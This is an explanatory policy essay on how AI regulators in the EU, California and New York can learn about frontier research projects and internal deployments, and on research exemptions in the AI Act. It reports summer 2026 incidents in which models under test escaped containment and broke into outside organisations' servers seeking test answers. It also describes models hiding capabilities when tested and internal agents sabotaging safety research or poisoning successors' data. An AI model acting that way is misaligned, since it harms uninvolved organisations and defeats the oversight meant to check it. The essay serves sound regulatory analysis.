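# AI regulators' powers to investigate research projects, their scientific expertise and their cooperation across borders

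## What an AI regulator needs to know, and when

An AI regulator is a public body with legal power to oversee the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union and some American states now have such regulators, but they get much of their information around the time a company puts a product on sale. Regulators of other hazardous industries get information earlier. Pharmaceutical companies submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with live access to monitoring data. Kwon and Casper (2026) draw both comparisons in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* and find that under AI law, by contrast, developers have few duties to disclose anything about a model that they are still building or using only in-house.

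The timing matters because an AI project could cause harm before its product is sold. A regulator that first learns of a dangerous project from an accident is too late to prevent that accident. But investigating earlier exposes trade secrets and takes up the time of skilled people at both the regulator and the developer, often over projects that would have come to nothing.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a model that can perform a wide range of tasks. EU law regulates such models separately from the products that companies build on them. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable of these models. Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights, including by theft, can run the model if they have enough hardware.

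Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance from the number and speed of the chips and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. Above that total, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and stricter duties apply. California's threshold is 10^26 operations.

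Compute is a rough guide to danger, though lawmakers like it because they can write it into a statute as a number. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that the criteria for registering models may not track risk. They cite a small drug-discovery system that, in under six hours, produced 40,000 candidate molecules above a chosen level of predicted toxicity, including the nerve agent VX. No compute threshold now in force would cover a system that small.

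### The life of a model

A frontier model begins as an idea in a developer's work programme, the internal research plan that lists projects and training runs with their aims, resources, dates and safety checks. Some of these ideas are hazardous by design, although they cannot harm anyone while they are only ideas. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* gives the example of a developer that creates a dangerous version of a model to improve its safety methods, and compares this with gain-of-function research, in which biologists give an organism new abilities to study them. Outsiders do not see the work programme, only published papers, job advertisements and what executives say in interviews.

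The developer then plans a training run. It decides the size of the model and the data, reserves the chips and sets a start date. Most problems at this stage are omissions, such as a schedule with no time for safety tests or a computing site with weak protection for the weights. Changing the plan is also cheapest at this point, because the company has not yet spent the money. Outsiders may notice a large data centre being built, but they cannot tell from the building which model will run in it.

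During training, the model can acquire abilities that nobody planned and that testers find hard to detect. Developers test unfinished versions, and this testing carries its own risks. In the summer of 2026, AI models under test got out of the environments meant to contain them. Test results can also be misleading. The Centre for Future Generations considers it plausible that a sufficiently advanced model will notice that it is being tested and hide dangerous capabilities, and it reports early signs that models already recognise tests. The model's weights can be stolen as soon as the first version is saved. People outside the company can see almost none of this.

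Internal deployment means using a model inside the organisation that built it, without releasing it to outsiders. Kwon and Casper argue that this stage deserves more attention than it gets. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because the public product's refusals and filters get in the way of research. Internal models may also have permissions that no customer would get, such as to read the company's private code, change experimental code or launch new training runs. An employee could use such a system to cause harm deliberately, or cause it accidentally through a badly written instruction. The work these models do also feeds into later models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has reported that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

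Internal deployment produces no customer complaints or press reviews, so information comes out only when the company decides to disclose it. The regulator also has no obvious dates on which to check an internal system. Public products have numbered versions because customers want stability, but engineers can retrain an internal system and connect it to other systems from one week to the next.

Release gives the public its first chance to examine a model. Users report faults, researchers test the model, and journalists and competitors look for weaknesses. Harm can now spread across the whole user base, and if the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them. Outsiders still see only part of the system. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that researchers often could not access the base model underneath a product, or components such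 as its content filters, and that developers shared no information about usage trends.

A regulator would need to know several things that, according to Kwon and Casper, governments cannot at present reliably determine: which systems companies are running internally, what those systems can do, how staff use them, whether staff follow the stated safety protocols, and what worrying behaviour has turned up. At earlier stages, it would also need to know which large runs are coming and what checks the developer has planned for them.

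Guha and colleagues urge caution about building heavy regulation on such worries. They recall that in 2010 commentators feared amateurs would use synthetic biology to make pathogens at home, but the amateurs were mostly learning the basics. They argue that making a bioweapon takes a laboratory and raw materials as well as advice, so controlling those may work better than regulating AI models. Their essay dates from about the end of 2023, and its estimate of what models can contribute is out of date, but it is still important to ask whether a rule fits the harm. That concern is a stronger objection to licensing than to gathering information, and Guha and colleagues themselves recommend that governments learn more about emerging risks, for instance through reporting of adverse events.

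### The powers that produce information

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, discovers in April that it can break into well-defended computer networks, and in May starts using it on the company's own code without telling anyone. A legislature could give a regulator seven ways to find out, which run roughly from least to most intrusive.

Public disclosure is a duty to publish certain documents, such as a description of how the company tests its models. The regulator would learn from these that the developer has a policy on dangerous capabilities, but nothing about the model. Disclosure is inexpensive and lets anyone read the documents. But Guha and colleagues point out that a rule may call for information that nobody can collect, and that an agency without technical staff cannot verify what companies publish.

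Advance notice is a duty to tell the regulator about a project before it starts or before it passes a set threshold. In the example, officials would have known over the winter that a run of a certain size was coming, and could have noted the April date. A register of models, listing their size, architecture, data and compute, serves a similar purpose. But a notice describes what the company expects to happen, and the developer did not expect the April result.

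An information request is a formal demand for documents or answers, normally backed by a penalty for refusal or false answers. Officials could use one to obtain the April test report and the May decision, but only if they knew enough to ask. Kwon and Casper illustrate this difficulty with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill introduced in September 2025. It would let regulators request code, data and even weights, but they would already have to know which companies to investigate, and a purely internal system gives them no clue. Oversight then "requires information that only oversight could compel". This is the best argument for advance notice as well as requests, since officials need only a short notice to know where to direct a long request.

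Interviews give the regulator information that nobody wrote down. The engineer who ran the April tests may think the tests understated the danger, or may remember a manager cutting them short. Such testimony depends on the employee's memory and on how safe they feel speaking.

In an inspection, officials examine premises, records or computer systems, or question staff, where the work is done. They can look at material the company did not select for them. They might learn from logs that the testers had used an earlier version of the model than the one that went into use in May, or that the model had launched training runs of its own.

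With model access, a regulator can test a model directly instead of relying on the company's account of what it can do. How much the regulator learns depends on the depth of access, which ranges from ordinary queries to the weights, code and internal versions. An official who can only query the public product is testing the model and its filters together, and learns little about the unfiltered version that staff use. Deep access also helps with models that can detect when they are being tested, because an examiner can vary the conditions and study the model's internal workings as well as its answers. The ranking is least precise for model access, because a few queries from a government office disturb a company far less than an inspection does, while a copy of the weights is the most sensitive thing the company owns.

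Everything described so far shows a company at one moment, while officials assigned to it continuously can see how it changes. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* describes how far this goes in nuclear power and finance, where supervisors can demand almost any company document, question staff and attend internal meetings. An official with these powers might have been present in May. Supervisors can even require that all business conversations take place on company email or telephones, so that they can consult the records later.

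Wills makes the fullest case for such a regime in AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, using bank supervision as the model. The law would require developers to submit to supervision before carrying out certain activities, such as training above a compute threshold. Supervisors would start with regular reports, ask for more where something worried them, and observe meetings. They would learn about capability gains that a developer had not yet announced and how it was using its own AI. Wills would also give them discretion to act on what they learned, from offering informal advice to delaying a deployment or revoking a licence.

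Wills acknowledges that supervisors may defer to companies that could pay them far more, or use their discretion arbitrarily, and that the secrets they hold make them a target for hackers. In the full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills therefore limits supervision to fields where no other form of regulation would work and where the aim outweighs the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and thinks that frontier AI qualifies. Readers who think that reports and occasional inspections would be enough will disagree, and the answer depends largely on how fast systems change between inspections.

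### Who holds these powers

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties of those providers took effect a year later. The Commission may demand documents, evaluate a model and impose fines. It has drafted detailed rules for these evaluations and proceedings, and in response the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, called for stricter independence criteria for the experts involved. The Office learns most about a model when it is placed on the market. As Kwon and Casper read the rules, a provider must produce a detailed report on a high-risk model at that point, whereas for internal systems the main document is a general safety framework.

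The UK AI Security Institute tests models only by agreement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, credits the Security Institute with world-class technical capacity but objects that it depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group wants a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access to models and set conditions for their release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, also tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

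Two American states have gone further than the federal government in imposing statutory duties on developers. California's SB 53 dates from September 2025 and New York's RAISE Act from December 2025. In California, developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services has oversight. Both laws require developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Kwon and Casper note that the states receive these summaries without the underlying test data and cannot independently verify them. New York also requires developers to register, unlike California, but the register doesn't cover their internal systems.

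### Proposals for regulating research itself

Wills's supervisors could read a company's internal documents, including its work programme. The proposal covers only frontier developers, so it would not give supervisors access to university records. The Regulatory Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on law-making techniques, has treated research as a field of regulation in its own right. Its manager, Valerie Thomas, raised the question of government's role in "identifying, assessing and mitigating risks of AI in research" in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Thomas also listed a two-part report on AI, which combines general considerations with a comparison of national laws, and a four-part series, *Regulating Research and Technology Risks*, which covers research risks, technology risks, risk classification and a prototype regulation.

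The Regulatory Institute's *Model law on artificial intelligence* applies to the development of AI as well as to its operation and use, so a country that adopted this scope would have jurisdiction over AI systems before their release. The Institute offers the text as a set of alternatives and does not expect any country to use all of them.

In *Creating a regulatory turbocharger* (2022), Manfred Kohler, who founded the Institute and wrote the prototype regulation, argues that codes of conduct do not secure the same compliance as law, but that most laws are badly equipped too, with fewer than 1% having a complete set of control and sanction mechanisms. Because these mechanisms work in much the same way in every sector, the drafters of an AI law could borrow them from laws such as Uganda's Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2013, which Kohler counts among the few good examples. Hardly any government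 collects this knowledge systematically. The 1% figure rests on the Institute's own experience, and no published count supports it. Kohler entered the essay in a funder's contest, and it proposed more work of the kind the Institute does.

*The Need for Global Protections Against Existential Risks* (Kohler, 2020), published by The Regulatory Review, proposes an international treaty against dangers that threaten all human life. A panel would identify urgent risks by qualified majority. Each state would have to counter them on its own territory and seek help if it could not, and the other parties could take lawful action against a state that refused. Since a new treaty cannot override older ones without the consent of their parties, Kohler also wants a sanction clause in agreements on other subjects, such as trade, so that states could suspend their obligations towards a government that failed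 to act. These duties are between governments, and the essay contains no provision for access to the records of companies or universities, or for regulators to exchange what they find there.

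## When research counts as regulated activity

A regulator can investigate only what its law covers, however strong its powers are. If officials ask for the test results of an unreleased model, the developer can answer that the work was research and that the law does not cover research. A research exemption excludes some or all research and development from a law. The EU's AI Act contains several, and lawyers began to argue about them in earnest in 2026, after models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' computers.

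### The exemptions in the AI Act

Duties under the AI Act begin when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. A company places a product on the market when it first makes it available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It puts a product into service when someone first uses it for its intended purpose. Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use", so a company can put a product into service without having any customers.

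The Act also separates models from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the tool a company builds around it, with an interface, permissions and connections to other software. "Putting into service" applies only to systems, and the triggering event for general-purpose models is placing them on the market.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. Planning, training and laboratory tests therefore fall outside the Act, even when the aim is a commercial product, but other EU law still applies to them. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes as temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities.

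Article 2(6) exempts systems and models, and their output, if their makers build and use them "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Unlike Article 2(8), it still applies after people start using the system. But it is narrow, because both the building and the use must be solely for science.

The Act does not define scientific research. In *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and at laboratory scale, and does not aim to develop a product. By that standard, the exemption would cover a model that researchers train to have a particular flaw so they can study it, or one that simulates how a fruit fly walks. Apollo accepts that the Commission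 could choose a broader definition that includes research on the scale of a particle accelerator.

The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91* page reproduces, also exempts models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A frontier model in training is therefore not yet legally a general-purpose AI model. The definition of a provider also covers only those who place a model on the market or put a system into service. A company that had trained a very large model but released nothing would not obviously be a provider, and the Commission's power to request documents about general-purpose models applies to providers.

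Recital 97 supports the opposite conclusion. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, which courts use to interpret its articles. Under this one, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. The exception is a model that the provider uses for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

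### Does the Act cover a company's own coding agent?

Developers often use a model for months before the public can. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that Anthropic gave its staff successive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the model was still in training. Some models may only ever be used internally. Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the AI Act covers internal use, but sets out a case that it does.

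A developer that gives its engineers a coding agent has supplied a system for its own use, and so has put it into service under Article 3(11). The exemption in Article 2(8) then no longer applies, because it covers only work done before a system is put into service. Article 2(6) doesn't exempt the developer either, since the agent's purpose is to build commercial products. Under recital 97, the general-purpose model in the agent also counts as placed on the market, so the duties on systemic risk apply.

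Kwon and Casper adopt this reading. They cite Pistillo for it, though, so their agreement is not independent support.

The last step is the most important and the weakest. The Act's strict rules for systems apply mainly to a list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and writing software is not on the list. The duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply to model providers, so a regulator gains little by showing that the agent is a system in service unless the Act also covers the model inside it. Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope, mentions general-purpose models only in relation to placing them on the market. Apollo Research finds this objection unpersuasive because of recital 97, but a recital cannot create a duty that is not in the articles.

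The developer could also rely on the recital's exception. This defence would probably succeed for a tool that helps the company's lawyers sort contracts. It looks much weaker for an agent that writes most of the code behind the company's next public model, because that work is hard to call inessential to the product.

Whether the Act applies could also depend on location, because Article 3(11) refers to own use in the Union. Apollo Research lists other ways the Act could cover a foreign developer, such as having staff in Europe who use the system or receive its output. A developer whose engineers all work in California, and whose agent produces nothing used in Europe, could argue that none of these grounds applies.

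### "Extensively" in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act explicitly cover internal use. Kwon and Casper compared the two statutes as they stood in January 2026 and found their provisions nearly identical. Both define "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. Separately, a large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. It must review these assessments when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Its incident reports must state whether internal use was involved.

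Neither statute defines "extensively". Suppose a developer gives 30 engineers a new model for two months, and by the end it writes a tenth of their code. That use might count as extensive because of the trial's length, the volume of work or the engineers' reliance on the output, or it might be an ordinary experiment. The developer judges this first, and only it has the figures. The ambiguity matters less than it might, because both states require quarterly summaries of internal risk whether or not a model is used extensively.

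New York's law has a geographical limit as well: it covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

Under the pending federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a company that trained a model with 10^26 operations to automate its own research would arguably have to take part in the government's evaluation programme. But the bill punishes non-compliance by forbidding the company to "deploy" the model, which it defines as giving access outside the developer's custody. According to Kwon and Casper, the ban has no effect on a model that never leaves that custody.

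### Checks that go out of date

The first gap Kwon and Casper find in these laws is uncertain scope. They also argue that even where a law covers internal use, the required checks may be out of date. In their example, a developer assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day through February and connects it to more tools. By March the system may be far more capable, but the developer never had to disclose anything new if it judged each change to be minor. One assessed system can also split into several variants that develop separately.

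In the EU, new evaluations depend on changes to the model rather than on fixed dates. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how its signatories will meet the AI Act's duties. It calls for new evaluations when a model gets more computing power or new tools and permissions. A provider must reassess when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier case for safety. California and New York combine quarterly summaries with each developer's own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. In all three places, the company decides which changes are large enough to require a new assessment or disclosure.

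Internal deployment may also have no clear starting point. Engineers try a model, find it useful, give it more permissions and after some months cannot easily work without it. A rule that requires an assessment before deployment depends on someone at the company recognizing when deployment starts.

Kwon and Casper consider two kinds of replacement. A law could classify systems by function, based on whether the organisation relies on a system's work and whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure or runs with reduced safeguards. This test would closely match the danger, but the regulator would depend on the company's own description. Alternatively, a law could set a numerical threshold, such as the total computing power the company has used to run the model. Officials could verify this more easily, but the threshold could cover harmless models that are heavily used and miss dangerous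 ones that are not. A legislature could reasonably use a threshold to decide which systems come to officials' attention, and function to decide how closely officials examine them.

### Unreleased models and university prototypes

A developer that trains a frontier model and then shelves it does not trigger the AI Act, because it has neither placed the model on the market nor put it into service. The model's weights could still be stolen. California's law fits this case better because it defines a frontier developer by the training of a model and requires the developer's published framework to explain how it secures unreleased weights.

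Article 2(6) exempts a model that its developer built to be dangerous in order to study the danger, as long as that is the model's only purpose. The exemption applies even while researchers are using the model. Projects that are hazardous by design therefore have the clearest exemption in the Act, whereas an ordinary coding agent may be covered. The Act's drafters sorted projects by purpose, which is a poor guide to what would happen if such a model escaped or someone stole it.

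A university group that trains a program to recognise skin cancer from photographs is exempt from the AI Act while the work stays in the laboratory. But computer scientists usually publish their code and trained models with their papers, on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the drafters did not take this practice into account, and that researchers who follow it may be liable under the Act. The Act's definition of a provider includes public bodies and covers products that are free of charge.

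The researchers would have good defences. Placing a system on the market requires a commercial activity, and publishing an academic paper normally isn't one. The Act also exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, though not high-risk ones. Article 2(8) would no longer protect the researchers if they tried the program on patients in a clinic, because that would be testing in real-world conditions. If they founded a company to sell it, research would no longer be the program's sole purpose. Despite these defences, a small group that shares its work openly may have more reason to consult a lawyer than a large company that keeps a far more capable model in-house.

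### The incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a sealed test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the security test they were taking. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased model. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that three Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without permission.

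Google followed on 18 September. One of its Gemini models had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. OpenAI also informed the AI Office, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) point out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, so his complaint can only be that the blog post came first. An earlier case better supports his wider point. In May, OpenAI models escaped during testing and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the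 Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act required.

That acknowledgement assumes that the Act covers accidents during testing, which lawyers dispute. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, a digital policy specialist at the think tank cep, argues that the July incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The model was unreleased and the evaluation internal, so Article 2(8) exempts the activity. The duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55(1)(c), applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters regards the gap as structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers made a similar objection in October.

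Bastians and Herbosch conclude instead that OpenAI did have to report this incident, although developers may not have to report future ones.

The answer may depend partly on which models were being tested. Küsters's argument concerns an unreleased model, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, Article 2(8) would not exempt the tests of Sol, because they took place after its release. The exemption may also not cover some of Anthropic's tests. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, lists the models involved there as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal test model, and Anthropic has released Opus 4.7 to the public. A developer whose accident involved only unreleased models would have a stronger defence.

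The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the provider of an advanced model must manage systemic risk "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If this covers every model from the first day of training, it is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8). It makes more sense for a model that later reaches the market, because the provider must then be able to show that it managed the risks throughout, and a failure during testing would count against it. This reasoning does not apply to a model that the developer never releases or uses.

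Faisal attributes to Commission officials a bolder theory that the exemption ends once an escaped agent has effects outside the laboratory. Faisal names no official, and Article 2(8) does not mention effects. Its closest provision is the rule on real-world testing, but that rule covers planned, officially approved trials with participants, not accidental break-ins.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed on how the AI Office may use its powers on a model that is still being tested. He traced the difficulty to the Act being "product legislation". Benifei believes the powers are sufficient but the Office lacks staff and political backing. However, recall, the strongest power he lists, applies to models "placed on the EU market".

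By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the plans said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Publicly, the Commission confirmed only that it had sent both companies requests for information and was assessing the replies. If it goes ahead, the companies will probably rely on Article 2(8), and a court may have to settle what the article means.

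### Should the law exempt research at all?

One argument for an exemption is that officials should not decide which questions scientists may ask. Under recital 25 of the AI Act, the law is to respect scientific research. This argument is a strong reason not to require permission for experiments, especially in universities, where academic freedom has its own legal protection. It is a much weaker reason to exempt a company's use of an agent to speed up product development. It is also a weak objection to reporting duties, since a scientist who must report an accident can still investigate whatever they like.

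Regulating experiments would also take up researchers' time. Most experiments fail, and the time spent on paperwork for each could go to better ones. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn rule could discourage useful experiments, but they answer that internal versions of a regulated product should meet the safety requirements that the developer already applies to the public version. Researchers would then lose the unrestricted versions they now use. A better reply is that very few organisations train models above the thresholds in these laws, so a duty limited to them would exempt nearly all researchers.

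Most AI research is low-risk until release because there are no users to harm. This includes the skin cancer program before anyone relies on it. Product law rests on the same assumption, which holds for ordinary products, but the summer's incidents show that it fails for tests in which a highly capable model acts on computers by itself. The models entered the systems of organisations that were not customers and had not agreed to take part in any experiment. The assumption is also weak for internal deployment, where systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than anything on sale.

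Defenders of the exemption can reply that other laws already deal with such harm, since Article 2(8) leaves the rest of EU law in force and a victim may be able to sue. But Soares, citing Gori, notes that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. It is unclear whether a court would accept this defence because the developer never wanted the escape, or would examine what the developer had done to prevent it. Liability also comes after the damage, and victims have to discover the intrusion before they can sue.

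Finally, a research exemption works only if people can tell research from use. They usually can with a new drug, because patients do not take it until a trial begins. It is harder with an AI agent that does a company's daily programming and whose work also contributes to its successor, because that work is both research and use. The company then has an incentive to choose whichever description avoids oversight.

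Together these arguments support exempting most research from prior approval, but not exempting all of it from scrutiny merely because it comes before release. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones. A similar rule for AI would let developers choose their experiments but require them to report any that got out of control.

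## Duties to declare a project in advance

Regulators normally establish that an activity falls under the law, then demand information about it, judge whether the company complied, and enforce. Kwon and Casper identify a circular problem at the first step for AI that a company uses only in-house. Whether the law applies depends on facts such as the training compute, but officials cannot compel the company to reveal those facts until they have established that it does. Under the pending federal bill, a company could go years without taking part in required evaluations, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

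Advance notice avoids this problem because the developer must declare the project without being asked. It is weaker than a licence, since the developer may go ahead without waiting for the regulator's reply.

### The case for advance notice

The argument for requiring projects to be declared in advance has four premises: that serious harm can happen before a system is released, that a regulator cannot ask about projects it does not know exist, that project plans predict risk well enough to be worth reading, and that giving notice is little burden.

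In summer 2026, models under test broke into the computers of outside organisations, which supports the premise about early harm. None of these incidents was a disaster, so the case for expecting something worse rests on inference. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how it might happen. A model that does AI research inside a company could, if it was misaligned or an attacker had compromised it, manipulate safety research, insert exploitable flaws into code or poison its successors' training data. All of this happens during testing and use, so a notice before the first serious tests is early enough, and the law need not cover every idea in a work programme.

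Regulators can ask about projects they don't know of if they know which companies might run them. Every AI regulator knows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train frontier models, and could ask each of them every quarter for a list of large training runs, provided the law allowed questions about unreleased models. A regular request of this kind would in effect be a duty to give notice. Only a formal duty to come forward can reach companies the regulator has never heard of, and a company that wants to hide a project will not obey it.

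A project's plans are an uncertain guide to its risk. The European Commission relies on training compute but concedes that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and developers cannot list abilities that nobody expects. Officials can still use a notice to decide which projects to question, which is much easier than deciding which are safe. A notice would help them more if it listed the planned tests, the site's security and the model's permissions as well as the compute figure.

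Declaring a project in advance takes little paperwork. When the US Department of Commerce proposed a reporting rule in 2024, it expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and take them about 5,000 hours a year in total, or roughly 330 hours each if there were 15. Laboratories in the EU already notify authorities before some kinds of work with genetically modified organisms.

Loss of secrecy is the larger drawback. Charnock and colleagues warn that disclosures could reveal a new training run to competitors well before release, and that news of a big shift of compute to internal use could push rivals to speed up. They recommend giving sensitive details to regulators or auditors in confidence and publishing only summaries, or publishing after a delay. That protects a company from its competitors, but a government register of upcoming frontier runs would also interest hackers. Including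 less technical detail in a notice would limit what a leak could reveal, but would also make the notice less informative.

### Europe's two-week notice

The EU presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51 of the AI Act. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model meets this threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which gives the text as amended to July 2026. The provider may therefore have to give notice before the model reaches the threshold.

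In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute for a large training run before it begins, which they can do when they reserve their chips. If the estimate is above the threshold, the developer's two weeks to notify the Commission start. If it is below, the developer must keep track of its use of compute and notify the Commission if the forecast changes. The Commission allows estimates to be off by up to 30%.

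The notice gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it, but need not mention the aim of the project, the start date or the planned safety tests. A provider that wants to contest the presumption of systemic risk has to reveal more, such as forecasts of test scores, and bears the burden of proof. It cannot rely on the safeguards it plans to add, because in the Commission's view these reduce a risk that the model still poses.

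The provider can start training before it files the notice, and it does not have to wait for a reply. If it finishes its estimate on a Monday and begins training on the Tuesday, it can send the notice almost two weeks into the run. The Commission treats whatever the provider later builds from the same large run as the same model, so further training can give the model new abilities without requiring a second notice. The provider must still assess systemic risk throughout.

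When a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model, the Commission may designate the model as one with systemic risk and impose a fine, but it must first find out about the model in some other way. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* gives the maximum fine for providers as 3% of worldwide annual turnover and the start date of the power to fine as 2 August 2026.

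The research exemption makes it unclear who must notify. The words "will be met" make little sense unless the duty covers models still in training. But a developer that never intends to release its model could argue that the Act's definitions exclude it. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Until it does, officials can rely on being notified of models intended for the market, but less so of training runs that serve only the developer's own research.

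### New York's register and the quarterly summaries

New York requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement, but not to declare individual projects. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From that date, under the section reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to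 EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The statement contains the developer's names, addresses, main owners and three contacts. The developer renews it every two years, or sooner if the information or the model's ownership changes. Officials therefore learn whom to ask, which Kwon and Casper count as a partial solution to the circular problem. Officials still do not learn what to ask about, but the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could try adding a question about planned training runs to its form. A developer might object that the section covers only the developer's identity, not its work, and no court has ruled on the point.

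The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leave out some developers that a regulator would want to know about. The bill text defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started to train one and intends to use that many. A company that has a finished plan and a reserved data centre but hasn't begun training is therefore not yet covered. A "large" developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell could train a frontier model without registering. The Act also exempts academic AI research at the state's accredited universities.

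The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. At the EU's maximum rate, the same company could be fined $15 million. New York's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation when a large developer fails to submit a required document, and the registration might count as one.

The quarterly summaries of internal risk, which California also requires, give officials a closer view of the research itself. They cover models already in internal use rather than planned ones, but they can reach the regulator months before a release. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, lets a developer replace the three-month interval with another "reasonable schedule" that it specifies itself. In New York, the office must agree to the change.

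Charnock and colleagues observe that California's law does not specify what information about internal deployments developers should disclose. They propose asking developers how they have tested their safeguards, what tasks their internal models do, how long the models work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Regulators could compare some of these answers from one quarter to the next. If the proportion of changes that humans review fell from 80% to 20%, for example, regulators would have good reason to ask for the underlying documents.

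### Federal reporting in the United States

An earlier federal order, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, came closer than any of these laws to requiring companies to disclose their plans. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government collect information from industry. Companies that were developing powerful models, or showed an intention to develop them, had to report ongoing and planned training. They also had to describe their security measures, say who held the weights and hand over the results of safety tests. The requirements covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA.

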